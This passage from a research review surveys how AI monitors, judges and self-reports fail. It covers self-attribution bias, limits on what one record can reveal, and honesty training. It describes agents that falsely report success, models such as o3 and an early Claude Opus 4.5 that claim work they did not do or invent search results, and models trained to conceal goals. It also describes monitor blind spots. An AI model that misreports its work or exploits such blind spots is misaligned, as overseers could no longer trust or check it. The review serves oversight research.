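Guey and Bougault caution that they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. A model defending its own draft would produce a positive gap, and the interval's upper end is only 2.7 points, so the interval looks tighter in that direction. But the fresh judge always came from a different model family, and some families were much stricter than others. Models rejected 13.7% to 17.5% of fixes to their own drafts, while fresh judges rejected 8.8% to 43.6%, depending on whose drafts they saw. Llama's drafts happened to get the strictest judges, which lowered the overall gap and could have hidden some defensiveness.

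Even without this problem, both studies' results could be correct, because the tasks differed. In the tests of self-attribution bias, the model had to find any flaw on its own, while Guey and Bougault's edits pointed to the flaw. A model rating its own price patch might never think about "3,50", but an edit that handles "3,50" separately would point it to the mistake. The two studies also used mostly different models, and rules about capital letters leave much less room for judgment than code does.

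A model's general willingness to accept suggestions could also offset any attachment to its own draft. All the edits in the main comparison were valid, so a model that accepted everything would have been right every time. The experiment therefore can't show whether models would have rejected a bad edit to their own drafts.

### Errors that models correct only for someone else

In both of these studies, the model has to give a verdict on the work. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) instead tests whether a model corrects an error without being asked to look for one. The error, such as answering 3 to 1 + 1, appears either in the model's own reply, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, which the model responds to.

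Tsui calls the difference between the two conditions the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

1 − *A*(own) / *A*(user),

where *A*(own) is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer after an error in its own reply, and *A*(user) is the same share when the user's message contains the error. A value of 0 means that the position makes no difference, and a value of 1 means that the model never corrects the error in its own reply. On school mathematics problems, models reached the right answer 18.3% of the time after an error in their own reply and 88.1% of the time after the same error from the user. Those averages give a blind spot of 79%. Across all three sets of problems, the average for 14 open models that don't reason before answering was 64.5%.

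The blind spot comes closest to a missing procedure. It isn't a capability gap, because the models could correct the same errors in a user's message, or a structural gap, because both conditions provide the same evidence. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, although the word contains no information about where the error is or whether there is one.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In the ordinary collections of model answers that Tsui examined, a typical example contains no words that might introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two large collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, a typical example contains 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from the collection with 30 reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had small or, in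 some cases, negative blind spots.

This is consistent with the finding that extra reasoning doesn't eliminate self-attribution bias. Tsui measured whether a model gets back to the right answer while still working, and Khullar and colleagues measured how it grades its finished work. Training on corrections could make a model better at recovering from mistakes without making it a stricter grader.

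Part of the blind spot may also have little to do with authorship. Once its own reply contains "The answer is 3", a model has answered the question and would normally stop. When the same sentence comes from the user, the model has to respond. Tsui concedes that the design can't separate the effect of who appears to have written the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

The 64.5% figure also comes from errors that the experimenters inserted. For errors that three small models had made naturally and left uncorrected, Tsui could measure only how many the models corrected when the errors appeared in a user's message. They corrected between 4.3% and 10.8%. This is a lower bound on how often the models had the knowledge to correct the errors, but at least 89% of the errors remained uncorrected even when moved to a user's message.

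### Reviewing work in a fresh context

The remedy Khullar and colleagues suggest is to move the action and its record into a new conversation and ask for the rating there. In the comments on their post, they add that models showed minimal leniency towards their own patches when nothing indicated who had written them. A new conversation takes more computation because it has to process all the material again, whereas a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse computation the provider has already done.

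A fresh context removes a source of leniency, but it may not help a model find more errors. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 of its own outputs (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. A perfect review scores 100%.

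| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| New session, with only the finished work | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | 27.1% |
| New session, with the original request as well | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

A review in a new session that saw only the finished work clearly beat a second review in the original session, but its advantage over a single review in the original session could easily be chance (*p* = 0.26). The new-session review and the single review both found about 1.4 of the five errors, and the new-session review raised fewer false alarms (3.1 per piece instead of 4.2). Song originally reported a clearer advantage, then excluded one same-session run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Restoring that run would make the advantage statistically significant.

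Using a different model for the fresh review has mixed results. In Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*, GPT-5.4 did not differ significantly from a fresh session of Claude on the same material, but the two found partly different errors. One review by each found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. The pair's lead over two reviews by GPT-5.4 was not significant, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer rather than from combining the two models.

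*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) compared self-review with review by another model on 116 programming problems. The reviewer could read the draft but not run it. GPT-5.5's drafts passed the tests 71.6% of the time without review, 84.5% after it reviewed its own draft, and 89.7% after Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed it. When Opus had written the draft, no reviewer improved on it. Self-review can therefore help, but developers can't assume it will help every model.

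A much larger test shows that a fresh context alone may achieve little. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, review finished code without telling them who had written it. Each model reviewed 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong. Each wrong implementation was paired with a correct one by the same author for the same request.

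Seven of the ten models accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41 to 58% of the correct code. Even the best model rejected wrong code at most 15 percentage points more often than correct code, which gives a balanced accuracy of no more than 57.5%. Agents had submitted the wrong code as complete, so they had probably already fixed many of the more obvious mistakes. That makes the test harder than one with planted errors, but an approval step would receive the same kind of code.

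A model that reviews code in a new conversation may still see the author's account of what the code does. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested agents that review code. In one task, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a comment and the pull request's description both stated what the code was supposed to do. The reviewers spent only 8% of their steps running code, so they had little chance of discovering that the code did something else.

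A fresh context doesn't add evidence missing from the record, but a developer can choose which parts of the record the reviewer sees. For the price patch, the reviewer needs the original issue, the only place "3,50" appears, but not the agent's note that all price formats now work.

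## What no evaluator can tell from a single record

Reviewing work in a new conversation can remove self-attribution bias, but the reviewer still sees only a record of what happened. Sometimes a good run and a bad run leave the same record, so even a perfect reviewer has to guess. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) calculates the best score any evaluator could reach from a given kind of record and measures how far language models fall short of it.

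### An address with no owner

Suppose a shop's AI assistant serves all its customers from one shared system. A customer asks which delivery address the shop has on file, and the assistant answers "14 Mill Lane". A monitor reads the exchange and either approves or blocks it. If a fault has mixed up two customers' data, the address may be the other customer's, but the exchange would read the same if it were correct.

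Exposing the fault takes a second run, with the same request but a different stored address for the stranger. A leaked address will change in the second run, while a correct one will stay the same. Computer scientists call a requirement like this a 2-safety hyperproperty because showing a violation takes two runs. Xu gives two further examples from AI safety: whether a model behaves differently when it believes someone is testing it, and whether it deliberately underperforms.

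Xu chose 40 kinds of personal detail and listed four interchangeable values for each. In every test case, a program randomly picked one of the four values for the customer and a different one for a stranger. The assistant stated the customer's value in a clean run and the stranger's in a leak. Each value was therefore as likely to appear in a clean run as in a leak.

### The most a record can show

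The proof uses the same two rates as the example of 1,000 proposed changes. If a monitor approves a share *a* of the good runs and a share *b* of the bad ones, its balanced accuracy is ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2. The limit therefore depends on how large *a* − *b* can get.

A monitor that sees only the record has nothing else to base its verdict on. Leaving chance aside, it gives the same verdict whenever it sees the same record, so its behaviour comes down to a list of records that it approves. Then *a* is the share of good runs whose record is on the list, and *b* is the share of bad runs whose record is on it. Statisticians call the largest difference that any list can achieve the total variation distance, or TV, between the two sets of records. TV is 0 if good and bad runs produce every record equally often, and 1 if they have no record in common. Since no list can do better than the best one,

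balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + TV/2.

The best list contains every record that is more common among good runs than among bad ones. A monitor that chooses between lists at random can't beat it, because its expected score is an average of the lists' scores, which is never higher than the best of them.

Statisticians have long known this inequality. Xu adds a test in which the experimenter can set TV exactly. To raise it above 0, Xu made a chosen share of the leaks obvious by having the assistant state the wrong kind of detail, as in "your delivery address is O+", which is a blood group. TV then equals that share. The table shows the best any monitor could do with 100 clean runs and 100 leaks.

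| TV | Leaks that state the wrong kind of detail | Clean runs approved | Leaks blocked | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 40 | 100 | 40 | 70% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

At a total variation distance of 0.4, the other 60 leaks show an ordinary address. A monitor could catch them by blocking ordinary addresses too, but it would then block every clean run, and its accuracy would fall back to 50%.

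The limit is the same for any evaluator that sees only the record, whether a person, a program or a much more capable model. A longer record raises the limit only if the extra material differs between good and bad runs. Xu also placed the exchange inside agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns, in which nothing else depended on whose detail it was, and the models' average stayed between 49.6% and 50.3%. A real log might be more useful. For example, a line showing which customer's file the system had opened could raise TV to 1.

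TV can be above 0 even when no address proves a leak. Any address could come from a working system or a faulty one, so none is proof. But if a fault mostly exposed business customers' data, warehouses would be more common among the leaked addresses. TV would then be above 0, and a monitor that knew about the pattern could beat chance without ever being certain.

### The same limit with newer models

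*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related result by logic alone. Its example is a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same busy slot is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offered slots are free, so neither offer breaks a rule on its own. Only the difference between the runs suggests that the confidential reason affected the offer.

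In their proof, the rule forbids certain differences between runs, and a run can't differ from itself, so every run complies when taken alone. A monitor that judges each run alone and never blocks a compliant one therefore can't block any run, so it catches no violations. Xu's bound also covers monitors that accept some false alarms.

Pandey and colleagues then tested nine models as judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When they judged one step at a time, eight approved every step in all 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi K2.6, blocked a step in 3 trials, but it also blocked one in 1 of 30 harmless trials. All nine blocked an obvious violation every time, so they weren't approving everything. When the judges saw both runs together, eight caught the violation in all 30 trials and Llama 4 Maverick caught it in 17.

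The 30 trials were ten scenarios run three times each. The counts for paired runs cover only pairs with a violation, so a judge that flagged every pair would also have scored 30 out of 30. The first half of the result is better supported. It shows that newer models have the same blind spot, as the proof requires.

Sometimes an evaluator can't detect a violation because the gate has discarded the evidence. Pandey and colleagues ran an agent based on Qwen3-30B that could share calendar details up to a total its user had agreed to. It exceeded the total in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked each action against the agent's purpose still let this happen in 20 of 60, while one that kept a running total prevented it every time. The second guard needed only a record of the earlier disclosures, not a second run or a better model.

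### Three gaps and how to tell them apart

The bound helps separate the three kinds of gap. A structural gap is present whenever TV is below 1. If a monitor scores below the limit that TV sets, the remaining shortfall points to a capability gap or a missing procedure. An experimenter can look for a capability gap by changing only the model, and for a missing procedure by adding only an instruction that names the comparison to make. To check that the instruction doesn't give away the answer, the experimenter can also add it where TV is 0 and see whether the score stays at 50%, as it should.

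Xu divides a monitor's shortfall from 100% slightly differently, based on what a monitor can be expected to know, for example that a delivery address isn't a blood group. Let TV*ₖ* be the largest difference between *a* and *b* that any monitor with that knowledge could achieve. The shortfall is then the sum of three terms.

| Term | Size | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | ½ − TV/2 | Structural gap |
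| Knowledge | (TV − TV*ₖ*)/2 | Capability gap, if a more capable evaluator would have the knowledge |
| Utilisation | ½ + TV*ₖ*/2 − balanced accuracy | Missing procedure, capability gap, or both |

The match isn't exact because utilisation covers everything the monitor knew enough to work out but didn't. Finding out how much of this an instruction would recover requires another experiment.

### Nine models and a 20-line program

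Xu tested nine models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. At a TV of 0, they scored about 50%, the best possible score. At a TV of 1, where every leak stated the wrong kind of detail, they averaged only 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. A 20-line program scored 100% by checking whether the stated value was on the list for the requested detail.

The program had an advantage because it held the lists. Xu therefore ran a control in which every leak stated one particular value from the correct list and no clean run did. TV was again 1, but only someone who knew which value Xu had picked could tell a leak from a clean run. The table shows the split for all three cases, in percentage points.

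| | Plausible value | Wrong kind of value | Value picked by Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Models' average score | 50.6 | 60.9 | 49.8 |
| Irreducible | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Utilisation | −0.6 | 39.1 | 0.2 |

The small negative figure is chance variation. In the control, almost the whole shortfall comes from missing knowledge that a more capable model would also lack. For anyone outside the experiment, that gap is structural. Xu argues that when the value is of the wrong kind, ordinary knowledge is enough, so the whole shortfall lies in using that knowledge (utilisation).

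Xu tested how much of the gap came from a missing procedure by adding an instruction to check whether the value was the right kind for the requested detail, and to block the reply if it wasn't. Across the seven models tested with and without the instruction, the average score rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap. At a TV of 0, scores stayed at chance (50.3% without it and 49.2% with it), so the instruction didn't reveal which runs were leaks.

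### A second run and a rule for comparing it

When the monitor can't settle the question from the record, it needs more evidence. Xu varied the evidence and the instructions separately, with TV at 0. The monitor's rule was to compare the two runs, block the reply if the stated value differed, and approve it otherwise.

| What the monitor had | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% (second run imagined) |
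| Two real runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the customer's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

Having models make up the result of a second run did not help. In 62% of cases they repeated the value they had just read, and then almost always approved. When they made up a different value, the rule required them to block, but they did so only 15% of the time. They were right not to rely on a made-up value, but the correct answer would have been that they couldn't tell.

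Xu let the models answer "cannot verify", and they did so in 12.6% of the undecidable cases. No model did so in more than 24%. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean runs. An oversight gate that escalated only when a model answered "cannot verify" would therefore miss most of the cases that no reader could decide from the record.

Evidence without a rule helped only a little. The six models in the last row of the table could see both the stated value and the correct one, but one of them scored 49% until it had the rule. With the rule, all six were right every time, so they were clearly able to compare two values.

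The pattern also held for a real software fault. Xu exploited a bug in a production server that reused stored results and could hand one customer's result to another. Models scored about 50% on a single record and between 91% and 93% with a second run and the rule. (The main text and the appendix give slightly different figures.)

Xu's remedy worked less reliably for sycophancy, meaning here that a system's verdict on a claim follows the opinion of the person asking. Xu chose cases in which an honest system and a sycophantic one would give the same reply, so models given a single record again scored at chance. The second run reversed the asker's opinion. With both runs and a rule, the models averaged 83.9%, but individual scores ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini, which had scored in the high nineties on leaked details, scored 50%. GPT-4o did worse with the rule (89%) than without it (99%).

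### How much of the gap is capability

Xu concludes that the shortfall at a TV of 1 is mostly not due to a lack of capability. A trivial program closes it, the same models do very well when told what to compare, and the size of the gap was not clearly related to model capability. The correlation was 0.15, but nine models are too few to detect anything smaller than a very large effect. Xu also withdrew an earlier claim that the gap was independent of capability, after seeing how much the added instruction changed the gap.

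The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and they had little room to reason because Xu limited each verdict to 40 tokens, or about 30 words, in a fixed format. The original instruction was only to judge whether the exchange was "safe to release", so a model might have dismissed a blood group given in place of an address as a harmless glitch. A newer model that could reason first might have thought of the check unprompted. Similarly, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that Qwen3.5-9B applied a cost rule only when they gave it room to reason.

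After the instruction, 16.2 points of the gap remained, which Xu doesn't explain. The test itself may be part of the cause, because the 40 details included many numbers, dates and identifiers. A value taken from the wrong list could sometimes look right, as a date of birth would if the customer had asked for a renewal date. If about a third of the swapped values looked plausible, a perfect reader with ordinary knowledge would score about 84%, which is what the seven models averaged. The remaining gap would then be due to missing knowledge rather than poor use of it.

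Other studies suggest that how much a procedure helps depends on the model's capability. In *No One Monitor Fits All*, GPT-5 needed no special procedure to monitor agents. GPT-4o's AUROC rose by 0.31 when it judged a debate about the agent's work without seeing the work itself, and GPT-4o-mini gained less from any procedure. The choice of model also mattered in *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which covers insecure code and other misbehaviour. Open-source models consistently missed more than proprietary ones.

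Independent evidence also suggests that capable judges often fail to identify what to check. *RubricBench* (2026) compared the criteria that models write for themselves with criteria written by people. When a request was impossible to fulfil, the human criteria required the answer to say so, but the model's own criteria checked for particular software libraries, which led it to prefer the wrong answer. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, human criteria improved accuracy by an average of 27% across leading models, and more computation during judging didn't close the gap. *RubricRAG* (2026) likewise found that criteria written by people for the specific question helped judges more than general criteria or none.

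These studies don't isolate a missing procedure as cleanly as Xu's control at a TV of 0, because a person who writes "the answer should admit that this can't be done" supplies a fact about the request as well as something to check.

Xu is the sole author, and adding a single instruction moved the average by 25 points. A different original wording might therefore have produced a much smaller gap or a larger one. The bound is a theorem, so none of this affects it. The claim that models waste most of the available evidence because they lack a procedure fits these older models under tight limits, but someone would have to repeat the experiment to know whether it fits current ones.

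### Whether a change was needed

None of these experiments tested whether a change was needed, so applying the bound to that question is an inference. The bound may apply because the answer also depends on comparing a run with the change to a run without it.

Suppose a coding agent runs a test that fails, adds a short delay to the code, and reruns the test, which passes. The change was needed if the delay fixed a timing fault, but some tests fail at random, and this one might have passed the second time anyway. The log shows a failure, an edit and a pass in both cases, so even a better model couldn't tell from it whether the edit was needed. Running the test several more times on the old code would help.

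Some logs contain clues about whether an edit was needed. Suppose 30% of the logs for unneeded edits show the same test passing earlier on the old code, and none of the logs for needed edits do. If the logs are otherwise alike, the total variation distance (TV) between the two groups is 0.3, and no evaluator can exceed a balanced accuracy of 65%. The strong gate in the example of 1,000 changes had a balanced accuracy of 87.5%, which is possible only if TV is at least 0.75.

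In Xu's experiment, nothing in a single record showed whose value the assistant had stated, so the models could only guess what a second run would show. A code reviewer, however, often has the old code and the input that made it fail, and can work out what would happen without the patch. If the old code always crashes on the price "1,200", the reviewer knows without rerunning it that some change was needed. In such cases, a wrong answer comes from a capability gap or a missing procedure.

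An evaluator can't tell from a single record whether a change made a difference if the outcome without it depends on something outside the record, such as timing, a live database or another person's behaviour. If a shop's AI assistant reminds a supplier about a delivery and the goods arrive on time, the email thread doesn't show whether the supplier would have sent them on time anyway. Nobody can test what would have happened without the reminder, because it has already gone out. The shop could only learn how often reminders help by withholding some at random and comparing the results.

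A second run, where possible, can settle much of the question. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu made this kind of comparison by undoing each block of a patch and rerunning the tests. The models in their study had to justify the same blocks by reading alone, and their balanced accuracy was about 66%. Nobody gave the models the rerun results to see whether their verdicts improved, so we can't tell from that figure alone whether they lacked evidence, ability or a procedure.

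### What a second model adds

A developer who doubts one model's judgment may ask another. Xu did this to check an early version of the benchmark, which used handwritten pairs of values. Two frontier models each passed all 40 pairs, judging that a single record couldn't show whose value it was. But when Xu counted, the stranger's value was the larger or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs that had a natural order. A split that uneven would occur by chance about three times in 100,000, and a monitor could have beaten chance just by blocking large values.

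Fixing the fault overturned three of Xu's findings. One was that models given the customer's true value scored 90% without a rule. The correct figure was 68.2%; the original score was too high because the models had partly relied on the size of the values. The two reviewers' agreement was weaker confirmation than it had seemed, because both had missed the same problem.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even after controlling for whether they came from the same company. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend across 130 models,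 using a measure that discounts the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

They also found that judges favoured models that made mistakes like their own. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Similarity still predicted a judge's marks after they controlled for accuracy. Their evidence is correlational, and they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

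Later tests looked directly at panels of judges. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, their votes carry about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the standard. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. On the main dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On another, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. When all nine gave the same answer, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

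*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each chose the better of two answers 91 to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The correlation between the errors of frontier models and those of small open-weight models was only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to a panel of six frontier judges doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the frontier judges were less accurate and the larger panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%).

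Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this correlation, because accurate judges will all be marked wrong on a pair whose label is wrong. If 5% of the labels were wrong, three judges with a measured accuracy of 92% and otherwise independent mistakes would show a correlation of 0.56, the same as Hossain and colleagues found. They tested random label errors on their open-weight judges and saw little effect, but such errors matter more for judges that are seldom wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of judge made many of the same errors, and lists disagreement among the human raters as a possible cause.

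Other evidence shows more variety in models' failures. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested the common sense of 12 models. The pairs with the most similar failures were all among the weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.7's failures were the least like any other model's. Song's review experiment used planted errors, so its answer key was less open to doubt. Of the errors found by Claude or GPT-5.4, 41% were found by both, compared with 52% for two separate reviews by Claude. A second model was thus somewhat more likely to notice something new than a second review by the same model, though the two models' findings were far from independent.

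Even a fully independent second model couldn't detect a problem that a single record doesn't reveal. A panel that votes on one record has the same limit, because its members all see only that record. In the scheduling test by Pandey and colleagues, the nine judges came from eight developers, and a majority vote would have approved every step in all 30 trials.

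## Asking for honest reports, and training for them

When the record of a run doesn't answer a question, a developer can ask the agent what happened. The agent did the work, so its report could add something no outside reader knows. But agents often report success when they have failed.

In an informal test, two browser agents, built on Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, did four short tasks, such as logging in to a website, 20 times each. After every run, a program checked the state of the page against a condition that the agent had not seen. Neither agent reported a failure in any of the 160 runs. In 91 runs the agent failed but reported success, and in five it ran out of steps before reporting anything.

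The other 64 runs succeeded. They made up 41% of the runs in which the agent claimed success and 40% of all runs, so accepting only the runs it claimed had succeeded would have barely raised the success rate.

But Mistral Small reported an obvious failure in 18 of 20 runs, when the tester cleared the browser's cookies halfway through a login and so ended the session. The test was small, and neither model was among the strongest of its time. Stronger models make false claims too, though the known cases don't show how often. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) mentions that OpenAI's o3 claimed to have completed tasks it hadn't done, and that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 invented a report of search results, knowing that the user couldn't check it.

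### How a report comes to be false

A model may give a false answer even when it has the correct information. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models to censor politically sensitive topics. When asked how government policy has affected Uyghur traditions, Qwen3 usually replies that the Chinese government has always protected them. Occasionally it describes government restrictions on them instead, so it has the information.

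A model may also believe what it says and be wrong. In another part of the browser test, Llama 3.3 70B logged in, correctly took the Logout link as a sign of success, and then clicked it. Its final report cited the Login link, which had reappeared, as evidence that it had logged in. It misread the page, and nothing suggests it knew it had logged itself out.

A model may also lack access to the fact it is asked to report. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) gave models examples in which a star marked the right answer, then put the star on a wrong one. In one case, the model chose the starred answer and justified it from the content of the question, without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the process that wrote the explanation may have had no information about what determined the choice. They didn't test this inside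 the model, so the information might instead have been available but left out of the explanation.

Honesty methods try to make a model say what it believes, so they can correct only Qwen3's report among these three. Even if Llama had been perfectly honest, it would still have reported a successful login. And if a model can't tell that the star determined its answer, even a sincere explanation will be wrong. An experimenter can test for the star's influence by replay, which means running the same task again with one thing changed, in this case without the star.

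Greater capability may reduce sincere mistakes without reducing lying. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures honesty separately from accuracy, larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

To show that a model is lying, researchers need evidence that it believes something else, and they often lack it. Many experiments use models deliberately trained to say false things. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that such models often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. Their post about the paper gives the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model may have come to believe this, or it may just have learned to produce the words. In either case, a method that doesn't flag the claim as a lie hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

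### Prompts that ask for honesty

Casademunt and colleagues largely avoided this problem by studying models that had learned to hide real knowledge before the experiments began. They put 90 questions on censored topics to Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness.

| | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 42.8 | 17.2 |
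| Honesty prompt | 52.3 | 19.8 |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 52.0 | 40.2 |
| 16 truthful answers shown first | 66.1 | 25.8 |

GPT-4.1 mini, which has no such censorship, scored 94.0 on the same questions.

The honesty prompt told Qwen3-32B never to lie, mislead or withhold facts. It raised the score by almost ten points, but the share of answers that contradicted at least one known fact fell only from 36.6% to 35.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from extra true statements, not from fewer false ones. The smaller model, which was told to act as a neutral encyclopedia, barely improved.

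Honesty fine-tuning helped the smaller model much more. The training examples showed honest answers on unrelated subjects, such as admissions of an earlier deception. Over ten answers to each question, the trained model correctly stated 73% of the known facts, up from 26% before training. The model must already have known those facts, because the training examples included nothing about the censored topics.

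The improvement may have less to do with honesty than the methods' names imply. Showing the model ordinary chat answers before the question also raised its scores, as did fine-tuning it on ordinary instructions. Both may simply disrupt the censorship. A developer who only wants true answers about Tiananmen Square doesn't need to know why the method works. But it may help less with a coding agent that falsely reports finishing a job, because that agent has had no censorship training to disrupt.

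The example answers also worked on larger models, though unevenly. They raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 15.3 to 76.9 and Qwen3.5-397B's from 27.1 to 50.5. No method removed every false answer.

### Asking whether the last answer was false

A gate can leave the model's answer unchanged and use a follow-up question to check whether it was true. Casademunt and colleagues either asked the model whether its last response contained inaccurate or biased statements, or quoted the response as if another model had written it and asked the model to judge it. The table shows balanced accuracy, with GPT-4.1 mini as an outside judge for comparison.

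| | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Answer quoted as another model's | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| Direct question, after honesty fine-tuning | 61.1% | 63.1% |
| Answer quoted as another model's, after honesty fine-tuning | 79.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 91.8% | 96.3% |

Qwen3-VL-8B, which had been trained to state falsehoods, did worse than guessing when asked directly about its own answers. It reported fault in 52% of the truthful ones and only 21% of the false ones. When the same answers were presented as another model's, it flagged 29% of the truthful ones and 96% of the false ones. The model could therefore identify most of its falsehoods when the question didn't attribute them to it. This is consistent with Khullar and colleagues' advice to ask for a rating in a new conversation.

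These figures make both methods look somewhat better than they are, because the test left out partly right answers. The smaller model's false-alarm rates are also uncertain by several points, because it gave few truthful answers.

Hopkins and colleagues made a similar comparison across open models of several sizes. At every size, asking whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied worked better than asking "Did you lie?" Some of the advantage may come from the answer format, since the direct question required a single letter, while the other prompt let the model explain its answer and give a score from 1 to 100.

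Larger models were clearly better at detecting lies in this test. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts, Gemma 3 27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the kind of lie and the prompt, and smaller models were near chance. Size had a less consistent effect on how often models lied. Qwen3-235B lied in 20.1% of cases and the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 in 23.8%, but GPT-OSS-120B lied in 41.7%, compared with 25.6% for GPT-OSS-20B. A larger model may therefore be better at judging transcripts without being more honest in its own.

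### Questions about what influenced an answer

A reviewer may want to know why an agent made a decision, for example whether a comment planted in the code led it to make a change. The agent's answer can depend almost entirely on how the reviewer words the question.

In *The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), a self-published experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated 30 quantities. Each prompt included a false figure from unnamed sources, such as 54 million for the population of Senegal, about three times the true number. The models named the false figure almost every time when asked to list anything in the prompt that "could bias" the estimate. But when asked what actually changed the estimate, they named it in 8.9% of runs if they listed influences before estimating and in 5.0% if they listed them afterwards.

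Under the first wording, a model that names the false figure every time is correct, because any false figure could bias an estimate. But those answers don't help find the estimates that the figure did bias.

The second wording was somewhat more useful. The experiment compared each estimate with the model's typical answer when the prompt contained no planted figure, which is a form of replay. The models reported the planted figure as an influence on 10 of the 24 estimates that had moved at least 15% towards it, and on 15 of the other 336. Balanced accuracy was about 69%, but the models missed more than half of the shifted estimates, and 15 of their 25 reports of influence were about estimates that hadn't moved that far.

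Even this modest success may not require access to the decision process. In baseline runs that didn't ask about influences, the planted figure moved the typical answer in only eight of the 60 combinations of model and question, and in seven of them the typical answer was exactly the planted figure. A model that repeats a number from its prompt can detect the influence by comparing the two numbers, as any reader could. The paper's count of individual estimates doesn't rule this out, because many of the 24 could come from the same questions. Some of the 24 may also have moved by chance, since the models' answers varied from run to run.

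A gate should therefore include a question about what actually changed the decision, rather than what could have changed it. A model's not mentioning an influence shouldn't be treated as evidence that there was none. The experiment with the star had no such match between numbers to notice.

### Training for honesty in general

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, compared many methods on Claude models in five situations where the models gave false answers. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered multiple-choice questions correctly when the user asked neutrally, but incorrectly when the user implied a harmful purpose. In another, the experimenters trained a model to follow instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny doing so.

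The honesty training did not include any of the five test situations. Wang and colleagues generated about 10,000 system prompts that called for deception, such as one telling an automotive adviser to play down dangerous brake faults. They then trained the models on honest replies, in which the model admitted to its deceptive instructions or to an earlier lie. The average share of honest responses in the test situations rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% with an added prompt for an "honest-only" mode. Training on code, ordinary instructions or web text helped less, so the improvement did not come only from the models forgetting how to lie as they were trained further.

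Honesty varied widely across the situations in this average. Training and the prompt together brought it to about 80% or more in three of them. The weakest result came from a model trained to pursue a goal and conceal it. Training made 36% of its responses honest, compared with 10% for prompting, but most still didn't reveal the goal. Wang and colleagues were unsure how much this model knew about its own goal. If it knew little, some of the remaining false reports came from that lack of knowledge, which honesty training can't fix.

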